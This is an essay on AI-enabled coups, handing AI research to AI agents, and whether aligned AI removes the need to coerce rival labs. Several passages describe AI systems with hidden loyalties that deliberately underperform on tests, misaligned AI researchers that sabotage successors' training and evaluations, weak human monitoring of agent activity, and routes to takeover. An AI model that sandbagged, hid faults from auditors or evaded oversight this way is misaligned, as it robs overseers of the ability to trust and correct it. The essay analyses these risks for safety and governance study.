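The three risk factors in *AI-Enabled Coups* are AI systems' loyalty to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties in those systems, and exclusive access to the most powerful ones. Davidson and colleagues were writing about AI far more capable than any available in April 2025, and the two kinds of loyalty matter most once governments and armies use such AI widely. But all three risk factors could arise inside a company whose AI systems train their own successors.

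An AI system's loyalty to leaders could begin as an ordinary management decision. Davidson and colleagues imagine a leading project that replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers argue successfully that this would make it less productive. Nobody is planning a coup at this point, but the chief executive could later tell the system to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, and it would comply unless the instruction was illegal. An army that did something similar would probably face more outside scrutiny than a company replacing its own engineers.

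A system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve its users while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues distinguish this from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only on a few unusual inputs. A secretly loyal system would look for ways to help its real controller in any situation, as a human spy would. In 2025, building such a system without colleagues noticing would have been very hard, because the training took a lot of technical work and auditors could easily discover the simple kinds of deception that models had learned.

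Automated research would remove many of those colleagues. One secretly loyal generation of models could also train the next to be secretly loyal, and this could continue until later generations were running weapons or government offices. Davidson and colleagues think passing on a hidden loyalty would be much easier than creating the first one, because uncorrupted models might detect or resist the first attempt.

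The timing of inspections therefore matters a great deal. Suppose an audit has a 20% chance of finding a hidden loyalty. If five generations each face an independent audit, the chance that the loyalty survives them all is about 33%. If the company instead uses the first generation, once corrupted, to audit the four later ones, those four audits will find nothing, and the chance stays at 80%.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes almost the same process without a human conspirator. In its "misalignment cycle", a misaligned AI researcher passes its faults to its successors by interfering with their training, and hides those faults by sabotaging their evaluations. A hidden loyalty is a similar fault that someone introduced on purpose. Research on detecting hidden goals could therefore protect people from the system's owner as well as from the system.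 The bad principal problem does not account for this possible benefit of alignment research.

Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish companies' normal models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, including one called Hacker-Opus. Auditors might do better with access to a model's training data and internal workings, but a chief executive who wanted to hide something could refuse them that access, perhaps by citing security or trade secrets.

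A company's staff might have exclusive access to a system without plotting to get it. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June, so its staff had the model for about three months before the public did. A delay of that length would matter far more during an intelligence explosion. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone will produce three years of progress at recent rates in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. About three years passed between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and ChatGPT.

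A hidden loyalty could also give a system's real controller exclusive access to its best work. The system could deliberately perform worse for everyone else, including the officials who tested it. Those officials would then underestimate both the system and its controller.

### How likely is rule by a very small group?

The most detailed recent estimates come from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a Forethought newsletter article also posted on the forum LessWrong. Assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve alignment, nonplus estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

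Heads of government play a part in more than half of that 23%. Two routes contribute the most: a democratic leader could team up with a top AI company, or an authoritarian state could pull ahead of democratic countries in AI. Routes that involve only the leader of a company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. nonplus rates these routes less likely mainly because a company's own government could notice its growing power and step in.

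That fits the evidence on routes to power, which also favours states over companies acting alone. Company leaders are still a danger, because one of the two largest routes requires a leading company as a partner. A chief executive with no chance of defeating the government might be able to offer the head of government a loyal AI workforce in return for protection and a share of the power.

The figures are very uncertain. nonplus combined gut estimates of the overall chances with a simple model, but the model's inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around the results are wide. Breaking a guess into smaller guesses can reveal a forgotten obstacle, but it can also compound small errors. For example, if a route to power has four steps and each has a 50% chance of success once the previous ones have succeeded, the whole route has about a 6% chance. At 60% per step, the total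 is 13%, and at 40% it is less than 3%. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance for a single step is 40%, 50% or 60%.

The result also depends on the limit of 25 people. A ruling party with 500 powerful members wouldn't count, though the rest of humanity might have just as little say. The 23% assumes that superintelligence arrives and that developers align it, so it isn't the overall chance that a small group will take over the world this century. If there were an 80% chance of superintelligence and a 50% chance that developers would then align it, the overall chance by this route would be about 9%.

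Christiano's estimate of roughly even odds is not directly comparable with the 23%, because it concerns a particularly reckless way of building AI and includes the possibility that developers solve alignment anyway. If a takeover requires misalignment, the probability of a takeover given misalignment must be at least as high as his overall figure. Together, the two estimates suggest that m is greater than h, and so that alignment research reduces the total risk, but they are two people's educated guesses about different situations.

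### Handing over the research

People might also give control to an AI system deliberately. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests AI models, call the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents a "handoff". They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it, and making decisions about it.

The first two transfers are well advanced. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. At Anthropic, monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them. Only one or two in every thousand records are flagged, so people read at most about one record in a million. AI systems do nearly all of the checking.

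Automation is least advanced in decision-making. People still set the broad direction of research and approve the most serious steps, such as starting an expensive training run or releasing a model. But in one recent Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful contribution was setting the direction.

Competition encourages companies to automate the remaining human work, because that work limits the overall speed-up. Cutting the human share from 10% to 1% would raise the limit from ten times to 100 times. Keeping the last human decisions therefore sacrifices the most speed, even though those decisions may be the most important for safety. According to Pistillo and colleagues, leading companies expect AI systems to become able to develop their successors without people between 2027 and 2028.

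By November 2026, the idea that AI should take over much more than research had a name, handoverism. Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, defines it as the view that humanity will, or should, give AI control of its future gently and by choice. He thinks more of the important people in AI development hold this view than most outsiders realise.

The dispute became public on 25 November, when Mills (2026) reported on it for the news site Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, her sources described a consensus among some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei that people will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic rejected this account, and a spokesperson said that Amodei had always supported human supervision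 and that the company trains Claude to preserve human control.

Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as saying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security." Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* that he compared government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have also claimed for thousands of years that it makes better decisions. Amodei argued that even if the claim were true, it wouldn't justify giving up democracy.

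Other companies' leaders took a similar position. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that society should not accept handing over control. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that a future where AI could cure cancer but people had no control or voice would be "a terrible sales pitch" (BOL News' *Anthropic chief rejects giving AI control over human lives* reports both remarks). Dean Ball, again speaking only for himself, wants human institutions to keep the leading role in world affairs, even if they have to change in ways that now seem alien.

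No leading company is publicly defending government by AI, and the disagreement is mostly about whether their leaders mean what they say. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. He complained that some executives call AI a mere tool but don't build their products that way. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. Amodei's critics can point to his own record. BOL News notes that he predicted in late 2024 that advanced AI systems could become leaders that give instructions to people, and said in February 2026 that AI could be trusted with some life-critical decisions.

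Amodei distinguishes between AI governing people and AI carrying out whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He has mixed feelings about the second and doesn't think his views on it differ from those of other companies. The distinction is reasonable, but automated alignment research doesn't fit entirely in either category. Designing a test for deception is a task, while deciding that a more powerful system has passed and is safe to release is closer to governing, because everyone has to live with the result.

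He partly recognises this. In the same post, he called AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but warned that people may not be able to trust its work. He also said Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build a series of frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding, but he didn't say what limits should apply. According to BOL News, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that each version of Claude directly speeds up the development of the next.

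Human approval doesn't guarantee human control. Suppose a chief executive has an hour to decide whether to approve a new model, based on 10,000 pages written by AI systems and checked by other AI systems. The executive could refuse, but would have little basis for doing so and would lose time to competitors. If the executive always follows the system's recommendation, the system has most of the practical control, even though it obeys every instruction it receives.

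Keeping people in charge of these decisions would reduce that danger, but the companies are still far from the democratic control Amodei demands. According to Pistillo and colleagues, chief executives, chief scientists, other senior safety officials and internal committees approve the most serious steps. Davidson and colleagues consider leaders within AI projects the most likely to give a system a hidden loyalty.

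## Does automated alignment research remove the need to coerce rival projects or only postpone it?

Suppose the leading project's automated researchers find a reliable way to align very capable AI systems, people can check the result, and nobody inside the company misuses it. Rival projects would still exist (premise 5 of the objection), and one of them could ignore the method, apply it badly or never hear of it. In that case, the research would only have postponed the question of whether to coerce rivals.

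Seth Herd made a bleak version of this argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024). Herd expects the first aligned systems to follow orders, because people who run AI projects like power and because an obedient system lets them correct mistakes. If AI improves fairly slowly, such a system could not stop every rival cleanly. It would have to sabotage existing projects and then watch for new ones, and these efforts might fail or start a nuclear war. The people in charge would therefore hesitate, and more and more owners would acquire systems able to improve themselves. Eventually one owner would tell a system to hide, grow stronger and attack. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round, in which each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do.

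The attacker's system in this story may be perfectly aligned with its owner, so Herd worries about hostile projects as well as careless ones. The two need different remedies, because sharing the leader's alignment method makes a careless project safer but makes a hostile project's weapon more reliable.

Readers of Herd's post saw a tension between its claims that whoever attacks first probably wins and that a pivotal act is very difficult, since the leader could also win by attacking first. One answer is that a pivotal act can succeed and still be bloody enough to deter people. Another is that the two claims may be true at different times. Stopping all rivals might be too hard for the first aligned systems but much easier for their successors a few years later, when many more people own such systems.

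Another reader pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice, and a good adviser would warn against a war that everyone loses. That would help if attacking were a mistake, but an honest adviser might have to admit it if the first attacker would win. After the discussion, Herd thought the world could survive a handful of these systems under a few governments, but not indefinitely.

### How fast the risk has to fall

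The word "indefinitely" matters a great deal here. Let $p_t$ be the chance that a rival project causes a catastrophe in year t, if none has happened before. The chance of getting through n years is then:

$$S_n = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

The following figures are invented, but they show how much depends on the path of the yearly risk.

| Yearly risk from rivals | No catastrophe after 10 years | After 50 years | However long one waits |
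|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| 10%, halving every year | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10%, halving every two years | 71% | 70% | 70% |
| 10% divided by the number of the year | 74% | 63% | 0% |

In the last row, the risk falls every year, to 5%, then 3.3%, then 2.5%, yet a catastrophe is still certain eventually. The chance of lasting safety stays above zero only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. For small risks, that chance is roughly $e^{-R}$, where R is the total. Alignment research therefore removes the need to coerce rivals only if it makes the risk from them fall fast enough to keep the total small. For at least a 90% chance of lasting safety, the total can be no more than about 0.105, and a 10% risk in the first year would use up nearly all of that.

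The number of projects matters as much as the danger from each. If five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the combined risk is about 5%. With 20 developers, it is 18%. If research halves the risk per project every year while the number of capable projects doubles, the combined risk stays about the same.

However, even if the risk doesn't fade by itself, something else may end it. Suppose each year brings a 5% chance of catastrophe and, if none happens, a 20% chance that governments reach an agreement that permanently removes the danger. The agreement then comes before a catastrophe about 79% of the time. If the yearly chance of agreement is only 5%, this falls to about 49%. Postponing coercion can therefore be very valuable if a peaceful solution is likely to emerge during the delay.

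Nobody has measured the real path, but one informed guess differs from the second row of the table. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano in September put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These figures imply a risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expected the annual risk to rise at first. His estimate covers every developer, including the leader, and he called the figures personal judgements.

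### Would rivals use a safer method?

The leading project would not need to coerce rivals that wanted to adopt its alignment method. Developers had a commercial reason to adopt training on human ratings, for example, because it also made their products more useful. But BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that Christiano, who helped invent the technique, expects it to break down at some point. Its replacement may not offer developers the same commercial benefit.

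Delay is often the biggest burden of safety work. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. But it released Astra even though the model recognized tests as tests about half the time and the testers told the company they couldn't say whether it was safe. Under rules it adopted in 2025, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. If a company with a large safety staff behaves like this, a struggling rival will probably be less patient.

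A rival may reject a safer method if using it would slow the rival down. Suppose a rival that skips safety work has a 50% chance of winning the race and a 10% chance of a fatal accident. The leader's method would cut the chance of an accident to 1%, but the delay would cut the rival's chance of winning to 35%. The rival's chance of winning without an accident would then be 45% (0.5 × 0.9) if it skips the work and about 35% (0.35 × 0.99) if it adopts the method. A rival that cares only about winning, and thinks losing is as bad as a fatal accident, would skip the work. It would adopt the method only if the delay reduced its chance of winning by less than about 4.5 percentage points. For such a rival, making the method quicker matters far more than reducing the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.1%.

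*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that humanity as a whole could rationally take a gamble with a few percent risk of catastrophe, and that selfish actors should accept worse odds. Even widespread adoption of safety techniques might then fail to reduce the total risk, for much the same reason as in the dangerous valley problem.

Rivals might also hold back for their own sake. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* gives an example with two countries. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes for himself.) Each country thinks the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if both go slowly. A country that expects the other to rush has good reason to rush too. But if the other goes slowly, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that. So both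 can hold back without any threat, provided each expects the other to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to chase hares alone. It is more hopeful than Herd's prisoner's dilemma, because in a stag hunt nobody gains by betraying a partner who cooperates.

Carlsmith admits that the example fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger. It may also fail if alignment research succeeds. Suppose the leader's new method cuts its risk when rushing from 50% to 5%, and the risk when both go slowly to 2%. Rushing then adds only three percentage points of risk, and the prize is still control of the world's most powerful technology. The method would remove much of the shared danger that gave both countries a reason for restraint, but they would still be competing for power. Publishing the method would make accidents less likely but wouldn't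 restore that reason for restraint.

A rival would also have to keep adopting new methods. Carlsmith doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment once and for all, and thinks restraint should apply again at each new level of capability. A developer who cooperated at one level might refuse at the next, after a change of leadership or a bad financial year.

### Could defences contain the rest?

If some developers refuse every safe method, the leader might still be able to leave them alone. Eli Tyre argues in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* that a pre-emptive strike makes sense only for someone who can't realistically defend against an attack. If defence is easier than offence, building defences is at least as sensible as attacking first. Automated researchers could help with defence by repairing software, designing vaccines or watching for signs of a hostile system.

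*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines whether aligned AI could hold off an AI capable of taking over the world. It mainly proposes stacking many imperfect defences. If three independent layers each stop 80% of attacks, only 0.8% get through. But an attacker may need to succeed in only one field, such as biology or hacking. If there are five such fields and the defences in each have an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 77%. Raising that to 95% would require about 99% in each field. The post rates biology as strongly favouring offence at present, though it calls its ratings speculative.

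The post also points out that an aligned AI has owners who must obey the law, which matters more for coercion. An AI working for a private security company could protect its clients' computers but do little outside them. An AI police force could act only after a crime and only in its own country, while a hostile AI could steal computing power and hire people with stolen money. An AI army could act abroad, but its targets might treat this as war. Operating legally does give a defender advantages such as public trust, money and help from the authorities, but these might not be enough if the attacker needed to succeed only once.

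Some of this defence is coercion, such as breaking into a rival's data centre to disable a system that its owner wants to keep running. Installing a vaccine programme or repairing a bank's software doesn't interfere with the rival's project. If a dangerous system has escaped from its owner, the owner might welcome help, which would make coercion unnecessary. But if the owner denies that the system is dangerous, or wants it to take over, the defenders have to override the owner's wishes.

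In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) is pessimistic about leaving rivals alone. Byrnes argues that even powerful and well-behaved AI systems would often fail to stop bad ones, because attack can be easier than defence, people may not trust the good systems enough to let them act, and resources are limited. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The remaining options include forcibly preventing anyone from building such AI and relying for defence on friendly AI that people can't correct, and a supporter of the research-first plan would be unlikely to welcome either.

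Defence without coercion is more plausible against a careless rival with a much weaker system than against a hostile rival nearly as capable as the leader. A large lead would therefore make such defence more plausible, but it would also bring the leader closer to the overwhelming power that the plan was supposed to avoid.

### Where coercion returns in a research-first plan

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked through such a plan in 2022. He imagined a company called Magma that expects to build, within a year, AI powerful enough to transform society. Magma has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy something comparable. The scenario also includes an international agency that tracks dangerous AI projects and can act against them.

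In the first phase, Magma doesn't yet have a system that is both powerful and safe. It concentrates on alignment, tightens its security and looks for deals with other companies, perhaps including mergers, to reduce the pressure to race. It also shares information selectively, because a warning about a common flaw in training might make even a careless developer safer, but the weights of a powerful misaligned model would make that developer more dangerous. Karnofsky expects the hard cases to be in between, because information about making AI safe will often overlap with information about making it powerful.

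The second phase begins once Magma has an aligned system but other developers might still deploy dangerous ones. Magma now uses its system to strengthen the world's defences and to make alignment easier for everyone. It also keeps improving the system's capabilities, so that the safest AI remains the most capable. Karnofsky hopes customers will prefer systems they regard as safe, and that the resulting money and computing power will help cautious developers stay ahead. If this works, nobody has to shut down a rival by force.

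Karnofsky doesn't assume this will work. If dangerous systems are about to appear anyway, he thinks the agency should urge governments to suppress them, if necessary by threatening military action or launching cyberattacks. Magma's AI might help governments by improving surveillance and weapons. He also considers deploying, as a last resort, a system that might be catastrophically misaligned, if the alternative is to let others deploy something worse. These measures could come in the first phase of his plan as well as the second, so coercion might begin before alignment research is finished.

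The third phase begins when there is little risk of anyone deploying misaligned AI. Even then, Karnofsky expects some people and governments to try to use advanced technology to seize power, and several might make credible attempts at once. This is close to Herd's problem. Solving alignment everywhere would not remove hostile projects or settle who should stop them.

Karnofsky's plan differs from a pivotal act in that deals, defence and making safety measures easier to adopt come first, and governments decide whether to use force, ideally on the advice of a body that other countries respect. But he assumes that Magma and the agency are both well-intentioned and trust each other. He also gives Magma a lead of at least six months, while the leading companies in 2026 are only a few months apart. With a three-month lead, Magma might have to consider drastic measures before its aligned system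 had done much good.

Keeping coercion in reserve could create the concentrated power that the objection is about, even if nobody ever uses force. A threat works only if someone can carry it out, and that ability takes time to build. A government that wanted to be able to disable foreign data centres in 2028 would have to find their weaknesses beforehand, and Magma would have to keep its lead.

### What changes during the delay

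Waiting should at least produce better evidence. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that people are pessimistic about a US-China agreement because they assume the danger will remain abstract. If AI improves gradually, people close to the threshold will be able to see what existing systems can do. Ord thinks the two countries could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. There is some public support, since Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

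The same page contains the main reason for doubt. If progress suddenly accelerated, the leading project could pull far ahead before others understood what had happened. There would be little time to persuade anyone with evidence, and the project that had it would also have the most to gain by withholding it.

AI may help people agree, for example by making it easier to check how others are using their computers. Carlsmith thinks this could matter, but he expects AI labour to help less here than with technical alignment research, because restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. Even if millions of automated researchers produced a better treaty, governments might still not want to sign it.

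Meanwhile, coercion gets harder in one respect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 1,600 after four years. Few companies own 100,000 chips, but many more own 1,600, so anyone who waited to coerce rivals would have to inspect far more buildings and businesses. Carlsmith warns that being highly confident of finding every secret project might require a frightening amount of surveillance.

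Better AI would also make that surveillance easier, along with sabotage and military force, and would let whoever used them rely on fewer people. Delay can give the decision to use force wider support, but it can also leave fewer people able to stop its misuse by refusing to cooperate. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how the controller uses the time. Governments that spent it negotiating rules and strengthening outside oversight would be in a better position to use force legitimately, while a company that spent it only on improving its system would not.

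A pivotal act or an enforced halt may also only postpone the problem. According to Carlsmith, if the leader stopped improving, a secret project with 10% of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. At the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues report, these times shrink to about 15 and 30 months. A halt would probably slow that progress, since far fewer people would be working with far less computing power. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could enforce limits on chips for at least a few years, and possibly for much longer, but doubts it could do so for decades.

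Even a halt that worked perfectly would face pressure to end, because trustworthy superintelligence might prevent many deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Considering only the interests of people alive today, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and is willing to wait longer. He estimates that about 0.75% of people die each year and that other threats to humanity's survival carry a risk of about 0.1% a year. Delay is then worthwhile if each year of it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects at least the first few years of delay to meet that threshold easily.

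In both calculations, the value of a halt depends on how quickly it makes AI safer. A government that stopped every rival project but learned nothing about alignment would face almost the same danger when the halt ended. Research can also make the rivals' own systems less dangerous, which coercion can't do, so the two are better seen as complements than as alternatives. The more progress automated researchers make before and during a halt, the shorter the halt has to be.

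### Christiano's position in 2026

Christiano sounded much more urgent in his three Toronto lectures in November 2026 than in his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In an interview the same month, summarised by the blogger Zvi (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers skipped precautions that would slow them down. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows.

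Christiano told his interviewer that his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he thinks AI advanced mathematics more in October than people had in the previous decade. He also thinks machine learning could see similar gains, although that field is messier and depends more on computing power. Infobae reports that he now puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, though he has low confidence in the data.

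This weakens his 2022 argument that faster AI research would hasten the remedy as well as the danger. He still wants AI to help, but he no longer seems willing to rely on the remedy arriving in time. Christiano and Wiblin describe the available fixes for misbehaving models as promising but partial. Christiano gives his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, a chance of success closer to 10% than 50%. A low figure isn't surprising, since the Center is working on a backup plan for alignment in case today's methods fail completely, but a chance that low would be a poor reason to put off other precautions.

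Christiano recommends slowing down now, until companies and governments have the security and institutions they would need to stop later. The third lecture covers greater openness, shared safety standards and international coordination. None of this is a pivotal act, and he hasn't withdrawn his objection to labs attempting one. He has also warned that not using powerful AI while others do carries risks, which is an argument against one careful company dropping out.

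A slowdown that binds every developer would still involve coercion as premise 5 defines it, because some companies would comply only if the law made them. Christiano's position in 2022 left more room to hope that better alignment methods and clear demonstrations of danger would make legal compulsion unnecessary. By 2026 he wanted the restraints in place before alignment research had succeeded. Ordinary regulation at that stage would be much milder coercion than sabotage or military threats in an emergency, but it could bind a foreign project only if that project's government agreed to enforce it or other governments put pressure on it.

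## Who would stop rival projects, and how would rivals respond?

If a developer is about to train a system that most experts consider dangerous and refuses to call off the training, the leading lab, a government or an international body might try to stop it.

The leading lab may understand the danger best, but it has no authority over its competitors. It can warn them, sue them or offer to buy them. Breaking into their computers would be a crime in most countries.

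A government has much more power to stop a project at home than one abroad. In June 2026, according to Inc. Russia, the United States imposed export restrictions on Anthropic because of concerns about possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and the company temporarily closed access to the model. To stop a project abroad, a government would have to rely on sanctions, control of the chip supply, sabotage or military force. International law generally allows military force only in self-defence or with the UN Security Council's permission.

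An international body has whatever authority its members give it. The usual model for an AI body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites but has no army and refers serious violations to the UN Security Council. The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI projects, can each veto the Council's decisions. A similar body for AI might therefore discover a violation by either country and have no way to stop it.

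| | Leading lab | State | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Only over its own systems | Broad at home, little abroad | Whatever its members grant by treaty |
| Means | Better AI, hacking, buying up chips or rivals | Police, export controls, sanctions, spies, armed forces | Inspections and reports, with any force supplied by members |
| Consent | Its owners, at most | Its own citizens if it is a democracy, but not foreigners | Member governments, though perhaps not their citizens |
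| Risk of abuse | Removing competitors in the name of safety | Dominating other countries in the name of safety | Serving its most powerful members |

A lab that could act overnight to stop rival projects would have almost nobody's consent, and a body with broad consent would probably be slow. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what inspectors may do in an emergency.

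Any of these enforcers might also depend on the leading lab's technology. If projects are well hidden, inspectors may need the best available AI to find them. A company that supplied it could influence which of its competitors came under suspicion.

### Critch's objection to labs as enforcers

Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that a lab does harm by intending to shut others down, long before it can. Such a lab has to hire people who will at least tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. These employees distrust other institutions, which then don't want to work with them. As the lab grows, new employees question the plan, and their colleagues begin to suspect them of disloyalty. If the lab builds a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it quickly, before anyone can stop them.

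People also change jobs, so other labs find out. They then have reason to fear for their property and even their physical safety, since an attack on their hardware could accidentally injure someone. Critch expects them to respond by racing harder and taking more risks.

He accepts that a careless project will probably cause a catastrophe if the world lets it continue. But he thinks supporters of pivotal acts are wrong to assume that the first lab to build safe AI has to stop the others itself. Well before then, the lab will probably have developed other surprising abilities. It can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger, and those outsiders can help regulate everyone.

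Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, which would do less collateral damage than explosives. But he objects to AI developers planning to build these tools themselves. A city may likewise want its police to be able to raid a factory without wanting a competing factory to run the police.

In a later post, Critch imagined an "AI immune system", with a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would shut down any infrastructure running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he used "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank that such measures are frightening. His challenge is fair, because moving the tools from a lab to a public institution makes their use more legitimate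 but doesn't make the tools less powerful.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that demonstrations would lead governments to act. They had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous or more transmissible to study them, despite plenty of frightening results and ideas for regulation. He admitted that the comparison with AI is imperfect, but he thought AI would be the harder case, because people know what a plague looks like and no giant industry profits from gain-of-function research.

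Wentworth also argued that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of carrying out a pivotal act by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how others react. Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act in isolation from the preparation it would require, which would cause fear and panic in other institutions. Wentworth replied that Critch had listed the downsides of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting the major governments to act together.

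Wentworth was right that the comparison matters, but his estimate is a very strong claim. If acting alone is at least 100 times as likely to succeed as governments acting together, then the governments have at most a 1% chance. That was easier to believe in 2022 than it is now that governments are negotiating over AI safety and one of them has restricted a leading lab's model. They may still not agree on an effective halt, but a figure below 1% looks too low.

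Acting alone may also be harder than it looks. One reader argued that if a lab destroyed the world's GPUs, every government would treat it as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories, so the lab would have to defeat their armies or persuade them to accept its rule. A defender of pivotal acts conceded that destroying the chips would not be enough unless something prevented new ones, and suggested AI-driven propaganda or tiny machines that keep destroying GPUs. In effect, the lab would have to govern AI development everywhere for years, a much larger task than the first attack.

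There is still a case for discussing pivotal acts openly. Another participant in the debate argued that if one turns out to be necessary, a lab that has never been able to talk about it will rush into a bad plan at the last minute. Studying emergency measures in public is compatible with Critch's view that labs shouldn't be the ones to carry them out.

### What rivals would see

A lab that only plans to automate alignment research avoids some of the problems Critch describes. It doesn't need employees willing to fight the rest of the world, and it has no secret attack plan for an unhappy employee to reveal. It also has less reason to act rashly, because it has not spent years preparing for a confrontation.

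Rivals of a lab with an automated alignment researcher can see its chips, its new models and its growing secrecy, but not its intentions. They also know that the system could probably do capabilities research too. Even if they believe the lab's current leaders, those leaders might resign, or the government might take over the company. A foreign defence ministry planning for the next five years will therefore worry more about what the lab could do than about what it wants today.

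Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta, describe a similar problem between states in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state has reason to fear a rival's project whether or not the rival keeps control of its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it would give the rival a powerful instrument to use against other states.

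Alignment research reduces a foreign government's fear that a rival's AI project will escape control, but increases its fear that the project will give the rival overwhelming power. Suppose, as an invented example, that the government puts the chance of the first at 40% and the second at 20%, and that an alignment breakthrough changes these to 5% and 50%. The government could be almost as frightened as before, even though the safety gain was real. Sharing the alignment method would not help much, because the government would still lack an equally capable system.

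The lab could try to show its good intentions, for example by letting foreign inspectors see how it uses its chips. That would be more convincing than a public promise, although inspectors might also learn how to copy its work. Critch's argument therefore applies less strongly to the research-first plan, which doesn't create an openly hostile relationship but can still make rivals afraid and lead them to race.

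### The endgames Altman described to OpenAI's staff

OpenAI's leaders have discussed these choices internally. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman had told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. OpenAI did not publish his remarks, and the details come from unnamed people familiar with the meeting.

The first of Sam Altman's three AI endgames is an international inspectorate modelled on the IAEA. It would audit the most powerful systems before their release and check safety at all the leading labs, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*. Inc. Russia adds that it would track the use of computing power and energy, and that OpenAI publicly proposed such a body in May 2023. Altman reportedly favours this option. The inspectorate would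 leave competing labs in place and need the cooperation of every country that builds leading models, including China.

Altman called the second endgame the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had suggested an AI organisation like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The leading labs would merge, or do their research through a single consortium that supplied its models to member countries. Members would no longer have a reason to race one another. But the consortium would have no serious competitor, so whoever controlled it could gain more power than the head of any current company. Countries outside it would still have the same reasons for fear.

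In the third endgame, as The News International describes it, the first company to build self-improving AI becomes so economically dominant that it can "melt everyone else's GPUs". Altman called this the "Eliezer plan", after Yudkowsky, and said, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." The label is misleading because Yudkowsky never advocated burning GPUs, and the institute he co-founded now proposes a treaty.

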